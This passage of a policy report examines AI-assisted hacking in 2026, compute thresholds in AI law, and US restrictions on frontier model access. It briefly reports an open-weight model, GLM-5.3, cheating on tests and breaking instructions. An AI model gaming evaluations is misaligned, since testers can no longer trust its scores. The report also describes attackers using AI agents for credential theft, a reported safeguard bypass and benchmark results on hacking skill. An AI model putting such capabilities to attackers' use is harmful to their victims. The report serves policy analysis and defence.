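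All the hacking cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The attackers could therefore do considerable damage without the strongest models, but at least one thought a better model was worth a lot of effort. This Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

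### Google's view from the victims' side

Google's reports describe a similar change over a shorter period. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote mainly about attackers using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware faster. The May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed a real attacker had developed with AI.

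The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. It relied on a mistaken assumption in the code about whom to trust. Fuzzers are bad at finding such mistakes because they don't cause crashes, but a model can read the code and notice that one part contradicts another. A group of criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims, though they still needed valid passwords for each one. Google Threat Intelligence Group worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan and thinks it may have stopped the exploit before anyone used it.

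Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's style, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. This is reasonable evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Attackers who delete such comments would leave fewer signs that they had used AI.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case from Google's September report in which a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker then combined a coding chatbot, a prompt, agent instructions and written playbooks into a system that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The system fixed its own errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. The attacker supplied the initial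 access and the plan, while the agents did repetitive work that would have kept several people busy.

### What the companies cannot see

The companies that reported these cases can see only part of what attackers do. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not what they do with other models or by hand. It also says its published cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. This helps explain why AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations in its September report, while only 6.5% of the 832 accounts in the earlier study used Claude to move through a network.

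The attackers a developer catches may also differ from those it misses. Suppose 100 careless groups and 50 careful ones use a model, and its developer detects 80% of the careless groups but only 20% of the careful ones. Careful groups would then make up 10 of the 90 known cases, or 11%, although they are a third of all the attackers.

Some attackers run AI models without using the developer's service. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* describes a group aligned with China's interests that ran an open-weight model inside its victims' cloud systems. This gave the group free computing power and left no record with a commercial AI company.

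CyberInsider notes that Google's findings also draw on investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant, which companies hire after a break-in. Mandiant can find an attack whichever model the attacker used, but only if the victim notices something and asks for help, so attacks that nobody notices are missing from both companies' records.

It is therefore hard to tell from these reports how common AI-run attacks are or how often they succeed. There is better evidence that agents are taking over more operational work, because Anthropic and Google see different parts of the problem and both report it. Google calls the change gradual, according to SecurityBrief Asia. However, both companies sell AI for defence and benefit if customers believe that attackers have it too.

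### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, were a test of how quickly attackers could turn a publicly known flaw into mass harm. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found the underlying bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so PHP's maintainers left them unfixed. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif built working exploits with the help of AI.

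Calif reported the flaws to the maintainers privately, but details leaked before the fixes were ready. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) quotes researchers at Google-owned Wiz, who wrote that the impact "cannot be overstated". *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began soon after the fixes appeared.

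PHP's maintainers responded quickly, releasing corrected versions on 21 October, and organisations around the world rushed to install them (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*).

By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory's sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, but the researcher's setup had made the attack easier. There was no public report of a break-in at a real organisation. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

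A 4 November headline on an article by Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, nevertheless said the exploit "ravages servers". The other reports don't support that. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, a question that would be unlikely after a wave of break-ins.

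Another reason was that the flaws were very difficult to exploit reliably. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria judged in late October that none of the publicly available exploits worked. Calif and another security company, Trail of Bits, apparently had working exploits but did not release them. Trail of Bits' chief executive said its version worked against normal server configurations, so a reliable attack was possible.

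A simple calculation shows how much reliability matters. If N servers are reachable, a share u have not installed the fix, an exploit suits a share v of those, and it works with probability r, then

servers compromised = N × u × v × r.

In a hypothetical case where 500,000 servers lack the fix, a fragile exploit that suits 2% of configurations and works 10% of the time would compromise 1,000 of them, while one that suits 80% and works 90% of the time would compromise 360,000. Updating half of those servers would halve either number, but the second exploit would still compromise 360 times as many servers as the first. Withholding the working exploits may therefore have prevented as much harm as the rush to update did.

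PHP2Shell fits Smeets's ranking less well than one might expect. The lack of a reliable exploit held attackers back, rather than infrastructure or organisation, since they already had servers and were scanning the internet within days. EternalBlue had spread so far in 2017 because the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit. In October 2026 many people with access to strong models were trying to write one for PHP, and few seem to have succeeded. This suggests that expert skill still added something to the models, at least for this flaw.

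That conclusion depends on whether criminals had exploits they kept private. Sanabria cites research suggesting that public exploits are a poor guide to whether criminals have private ones, and a spy agency with a working exploit would have had good reason to use it quietly on a few targets. The danger also continued after the October fixes. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a new flaw had reopened the same route, so defenders had to update their servers again before somebody published a working exploit.

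## Training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most dangerous AI models have to define which models those are, and most have chosen training compute as the test. A developer that uses more than a set number of operations to train a model takes on extra duties. The test is easy to apply, but training compute is only one of the things that determine what a model's weights can do. The test also doesn't account for inference compute, harnesses, ready-made exploits or human skill.

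### What current laws and bills use

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the duties that follow. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

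California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The definition, reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification by the developer. The law covers a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. The company must then publish a report on each new frontier model it releases and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

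The heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, as a California Assembly committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) explains. These developers must write, follow and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* summarises as outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

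New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The act defines a frontier model using the same threshold as California's law, 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

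The American figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about models they were training with more than 10²⁶ operations, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

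Congress has not yet passed a threshold of its own. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a September 2025 bill that also used 10²⁶. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, used the same figure and added two tiers for bigger companies. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over 36 months. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to check whether they keep catastrophic risk acceptably low.

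*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The comparison gives no compute trigger for any of them. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't give one either. The July text is therefore the clearest recent example of how Congress might set a compute threshold.

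A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would set a lower threshold, 10²⁵, according to a post by the investor David Sacks reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

### Estimating a model's training compute

For a language model, engineers estimate training compute as

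C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight contributed to the error. That takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

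Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figures for Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B. Its training compute is

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is 63% of the EU threshold and about 6% of California's. With the same training data, a model would need about 111 billion parameters to reach the EU threshold and ten times as many to reach California's.

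Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then includes only those. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, uses 32 billion per token. Its developer, Moonshot AI, trained it on about 30 trillion tokens in two stages, which gives about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP before any further training. By this estimate, the model is below the EU threshold and far below the American ones, though the AgentFlow experiment used it to find ten zero-days in Chrome, including critical ones.

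### An attack run is tiny by comparison

Running a finished model takes only the first two operations per parameter, so each token costs about 2N. An attack that uses 100 million tokens, the budget AISI gave Mythos Preview on its simulated company network, would take the 70-billion-parameter model

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Training took about 450,000 times as much. In general, for an attack that uses T tokens, the ratio is

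6ND / 2NT = 3D / T.

N cancels out, so the ratio is the same for a model of any size with the same training data. The estimate leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text in the context window. Including it could make the attack's compute several times larger, but the total would still be less than 1/100,000 of the training compute.

Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, training the example model would take about 2,500 chips three months, while the attack would take one chip about 12 hours. Real chips run well below full speed, so both would take longer. A cloud company could hardly overlook the training run, but the attacker's usage would look like any other customer's.

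The EU's rule for modified models, which the Commission published in July 2025, also leaves out a great deal. It applies only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train on another five trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of hacking examples would use about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of one percent of the original compute. A harness uses no training compute, so the rule would not apply to AgentFlow's search or EvoHunt's playbooks, however much they added to an attacker's success.

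The one-third rule sensibly spares the many small companies that adapt a model to their own needs. But the size of a change to the weights is a poor predictor of how much the model's capabilities will change.

### Getting the same capability from less training

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that this requirement had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. A capability that first appeared in a model trained at California's compute threshold would then require only a tenth as much compute, which is the EU's threshold.

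The cost of using a capability has fallen faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and about 0.04 cents within 18 months. If the cost of hacking fell at the average rate, a search like Anthropic's thousand runs over OpenBSD, which cost just under $20,000, would cost about $1,500 a year later. These are prices for running models, so they also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers. A regulator can't use them to work out how far to lower a training threshold, but they suggest that a high price keeps a capability out of ordinary attackers' hands only briefly.

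Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems step by step, can greatly improve its performance with little compute. In a 2025 article written with staff of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from it. The score on a difficult science test rose from 48% to 77%, and on hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, the main phase. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when it ran, rather than from the extra training.

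The figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, are firmer. It scored 10% on a mathematics competition when its reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. The base model used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning brings the total to about 3.9 × 10²⁴, still well under the EU threshold. If another company had applied the same reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's base model, its compute would also have been below the one-third threshold.

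Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's measured capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the original training compute. Laws usually count only the compute used to train the student, although much of what the student learns comes from the compute used to train the teacher. Meta used distillation for its smaller Llama 4 models, and Epoch AI describes it as increasingly standard among leading developers, mainly because small models are cheaper to run.

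Models can also write training data for other models. Producing such data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually high share. The EU counts this compute towards its threshold, but Biden's order did not. Neither clearly counted the reward models that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, which can also take a lot of compute to build and run.

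A user can also make up for less training by using more compute at inference. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, including better tools and prompts, can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that would be equivalent to training with between 3 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the same weights, the model could therefore perform like one above the EU threshold and perhaps above California's. The gains depend heavily on the task, as the tests of inference compute showed for hacking and medicine.

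### A filter or a measure of danger?

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, acknowledge that training compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but defend using it to choose which models deserve a closer look. More compute generally makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction tends to bring greater capabilities, and more capable models can do more harm.

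Compute also has practical advantages over other things a regulator might measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A cloud company can confirm the amount without seeing the developer's methods. Since compute costs money, a high threshold spares companies with few resources. Evading the threshold profitably is also hard, because training with less compute and the same methods usually produces a weaker model.

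They would therefore use the threshold to trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and use the results to decide which safeguards the developer needs. A law could still require some precautions from the start, provided the developer could drop them if tests showed they were unnecessary.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, was much less optimistic in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms the older and much larger Falcon 180B. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the 6ND estimate Llama used less than a fifth as much compute.

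Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misses what the thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. Their reply mostly holds for the EU Act and Biden's order, which attached notification and testing to their thresholds. It holds less well for the July FRONTIER Act, which would use its threshold for more than selecting models to test. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary could not use that power on an equally dangerous smaller model, even if tests revealed the danger.

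Epoch AI's position is between the two. It thinks compute is becoming a worse proxy as training methods multiply, but expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing first in the models that cost the most compute. (Its co-writers work for a company that such thresholds regulate, though the article does not recommend abolishing them.)

Whether a compute threshold works well enough depends on whether a law has to catch the first model with a dangerous ability or every model that has it. Thresholds are fairly good at catching the first model. The leading American developers rarely publish their training compute any more, but their strongest models are almost certainly above 10²⁶. If AISI is right that the best open-weight models match closed ones on its hacking tests four to seven months later, a government that tests the closed model promptly has a few months to warn software makers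 and get flaws fixed. Many of the cheaper models that later gain the same ability will be below the threshold, as Kimi K2.5 appears to be.

The part of Heim and Koessler's defence that recommends counting only pre-training is out of date, and California and the EU were right to include later training. Heim and Koessler argued that later training usually added about 1% and at most about 14%, and that developers repeat it too often to keep measuring it. They wrote before reasoning training became common. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At those rates, a stage that starts with a tenth as much compute as pre-training catches up in about four to seven months. Growth that fast has to slow once the stage takes up most of a developer's chips, but by then a count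 of pre-training alone would miss half the total.

### Five ways to repair the threshold

Critics and lawmakers have suggested several changes, and each would bring in some of the models that now escape.

| Repair | What it would catch | What would still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Count all the compute behind a model | Heavy reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation | Models with more efficient algorithms |
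| Lower the threshold over time | Efficient models, along with many harmless ones | Small models that become dangerous with a good harness |
| Count inference compute | Almost nothing useful | Nearly every attack |
| Cover large developers whatever their compute | Their efficient and distilled models | The same models from small developers |
| Test capabilities directly | Dangerous models, however their developers trained them | Abilities that appear only with later harnesses or bigger budgets |

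Counting all the compute is harder for distillation than for other kinds of training. If all of a teacher's compute counted toward its student's total, even a tiny, nearly useless student of a frontier model would count as a frontier model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 made a sensible compromise by treating a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model only if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. But this rule works only when the regulator knows which model was the teacher, and a company that trains its model on the answers of a rival's model has a strong incentive to hide that.

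Regulators who want a compute threshold to change over time must choose whether to lower or raise it. To represent the same capability in December 2026 as when the Act entered into force in August 2024, the EU's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁵ to about 9 × 10²³, with the compute needed for that capability halving every eight months. To keep covering only models near the frontier, it would have to rise to about 2.5 × 10²⁶, because the compute in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. The two results differ nearly 300-fold. A fixed threshold avoids the choice, but the capability it represents rises over time and more companies cross it.

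Hooker prefers thresholds that move with the models being released and that combine compute with other measures. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold. For instance, tests might show that models just above it are harmless, or cheaper computing might bring in companies that can't afford the paperwork. But to catch dangerous models as algorithms improve, the regulator needs the power to lower the threshold. The July FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them. Under the September 2025 bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The EU Commission can change its threshold in either direction, so it is better placed to keep up with improving algorithms.

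Counting inference toward the training threshold would add little, even though inference matters a lot to attackers, because one group's attacks over a year would use less compute than the rounding error in the training total. A separate inference limit would have to be around 10¹⁹ FLOP to catch a single attack run, but a programmer using an agent on a large project can legitimately reach that, since the harm depends on what the tokens are used for. A better way to account for inference is to require developers to test their models with inference budgets as large as a determined attacker could afford.

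Several of these laws already test a developer's size, but mostly as an extra condition. In California, the heaviest duties apply only to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earns more than $500 million. The July FRONTIER Act uses its spending tiers in the same way. An extra condition can only shrink the group that a law covers, so it closes none of the gaps. To close any of them, a law would have to cover developers that meet either condition. A company that had spent $1 billion on AI would then be responsible for a dangerous small model as well as for its largest one, and could not avoid the rules by distilling the model or training it more efficiently.

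A threshold based on a developer's size would suit the big American laboratories, which fund their strongest models and their best distilled models from the same budget. It would not cover a small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for hacking. Spending is a safer measure of size than revenue, because a revenue test may also exclude a laboratory funded by a government or a wealthy investor.

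Capability tests come closest to measuring what the law is meant to control. Heim and Koessler rejected them as a first filter because they are harder to carry out and come too late, after the developer has trained the model. Cost is no longer a strong objection to hacking tests. AISI paid an average of about $10 per run of up to 50 million tokens, so running 100 tasks five times each would cost around $5,000, which any company that can train a competitive model can easily afford. The law could therefore require a basic hacking test from every developer above a much lower compute threshold than today's, and reserve the expensive scrutiny for models that do well on it.

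Biology is different because a laboratory trial, like the 2025 one with novices, is too slow and expensive for deciding which models to examine. Written tests are just as cheap in biology, so they and compute will probably remain the first filter for biological risks for some time, although a high written score may not mean that a model helps with laboratory work.

The objection about timing still holds in both fields. Somebody has to protect the weights during training and decide whether employees may use the model before its tests are complete. Only a measure available before training, such as planned compute or spending, can trigger those duties in time. Because of the elicitation gap, developers would also have to repeat the tests when better harnesses appear. If a model then does much better than expected, its developer can restrict it if it is closed, but can only warn defenders if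 the weights are already public.

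## Restricting weights and access

When tests show that a model is dangerous, its developer or a government has to decide who may have it. The developer can protect the weights from theft, and a government can require a licence to export them. The developer can also keep the weights unpublished and run the model on its own computers, either for approved customers only or for anyone. These four measures stop different attackers, though debates about restricting AI often treat them as one policy.

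### What each measure can stop

A model's weights are a file, so a thief needs to copy them only once. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte per parameter, a closed model of that size would take up 2.8 terabytes. A thief could carry it out on a portable drive or send it over a 100-megabit connection in about two and a half days, then remove the safeguards and run the model in private indefinitely. Good security can prevent such a theft, but it also has to work against insiders such as Peter Williams, who ran the L3Harris division that made the exploits he stole. Securing the weights doesn't stop customers from misusing the model through the developer's own service.

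Export controls can stop a law-abiding American developer from sending its weights to a data centre abroad, but they don't stop thieves, and they are no use once the weights are public. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the United States issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule covered weights and not the models themselves, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A foreign customer could still have used an American model over the internet.

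Limiting a hosted model to vetted users addresses misuse by customers. The developer checks who is asking for access, records what they do and can cut them off. Most criminals would have trouble passing for a bank or a software maker, though they could still take over an approved user's account. The restriction also shuts out most honest users, so a common compromise is to offer the public a version with strong safeguards and vetted users one with fewer.

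A developer that keeps its weights unpublished can still monitor the model, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. But users lose some benefits of an open-weight model, which lets them keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs and rely on it not to change. The decision also binds only that developer, so the protection ends when a rival publishes an equally capable model.

### The directive of June 2026

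In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the roughly fifty organisations in Project Glasswing so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

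President Trump signed an executive order on the same day. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before releasing it.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests they classify as dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

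On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version. This included foreigners in the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

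Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that another company had reported a way around the model's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the department's evaluation of the risk. Kessler also said that such a letter did not need review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

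In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that someone had found a bypass but disputed that it mattered, describing the flaws found with it as minor and previously known. The company argued that no developer can block every bypass, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It supported a government power to block unsafe models if a law set out a fair and transparent process.

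Anthropic later tested its claim on other models. All eight could reproduce the single exploit in the report, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and an open-weight model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If that is right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere, so closing it did not protect anyone. Anthropic was assessing its own claim, but the government has not published evidence that contradicts the result.

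The government's better argument was that a delay could help defenders, however minor the bypass was. But that would have been a reason to hold the model back before its release, and the government had reportedly approved the release.

The directive's legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick used export law to control who could use a hosted model, although the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power, which suggests that the department did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

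On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government trusted a list of known users more than it trusted classifiers. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that month, at the government's request.

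Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

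### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting a closed model loses most of its value once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable one. To estimate how long that takes, testers match an open-weight model with a closed model that has similar scores and count the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

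The estimate rests on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, ran its own benchmarks on GLM-5.2 and reached a similar result in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap is slightly longer for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking ability. The most recent result in the table comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

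| Open-weight model | Type of test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
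| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on three newer simulated networks | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The results agree well given that the tests used different tasks, but the comparisons on simulated networks rest on few examples. AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the real gap may be slightly shorter.

A gap in months also says little about how different the models are, because that depends on how fast the best models improve. If the time horizon, the length of task that a model can reliably complete, doubles every d months, then a gap of L months means that

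closed horizon / open horizon = 2^(L/d).

If d is 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a gap of 4 to 7 months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. The older gap of 6 to 10 months would mean tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long. But if progress speeds up, a gap of the same number of months means a much larger difference in capability. AISI warned in July that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

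### Kimi K3 and its successors

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had reached only step 11.

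The difference was larger on ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. On average, the leading American models managed to run code of their choice through 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did so through none. With only 41 tries, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, but that is far below the leaders' 49%.

Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones with the same token limit. Kimi K3 was therefore about five months behind on that test, in line with AISI's general estimate. The April jump fell within those five months, so the best open-weight model still lacked the ability that had worried Anthropic most. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's training may also explain the gap. A US official has accused Moonshot of training the model on Claude's answers, which would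 contain little advanced hacking because Claude's safeguards block it.

Irregular's tests showed a similar pattern. Among the open-weight models Irregular had tested, Kimi K3 was the first to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. No publicly tested model could solve any of its challenges at the end of 2025, and closed models first did so in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved none of the challenges in Irregular's hardest set, which requires vulnerability research on real targets.

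Open-weight models soon caught up with Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back its weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. By that measure, Anthropic's April restriction gave defenders a little under five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in describing the release as dangerous, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Some of GLM-5.3's scores may be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks but break instructions in other tests.

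Moonshot says it then tried to make an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, safer by removing hacking data from its training set (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AISI still found the model about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking three new simulated networks with stronger security. Without a version trained on the full data, nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much the removal reduced the model's hacking ability, but it evidently did not keep the model below the level of the best closed models of June.

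AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range (presumably Zero Energy), which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every completed run. As of December 2026, restricting the newest closed models therefore still denies attackers capabilities they can't download, while restricting Mythos 5 denies them much less.

### The case for restriction

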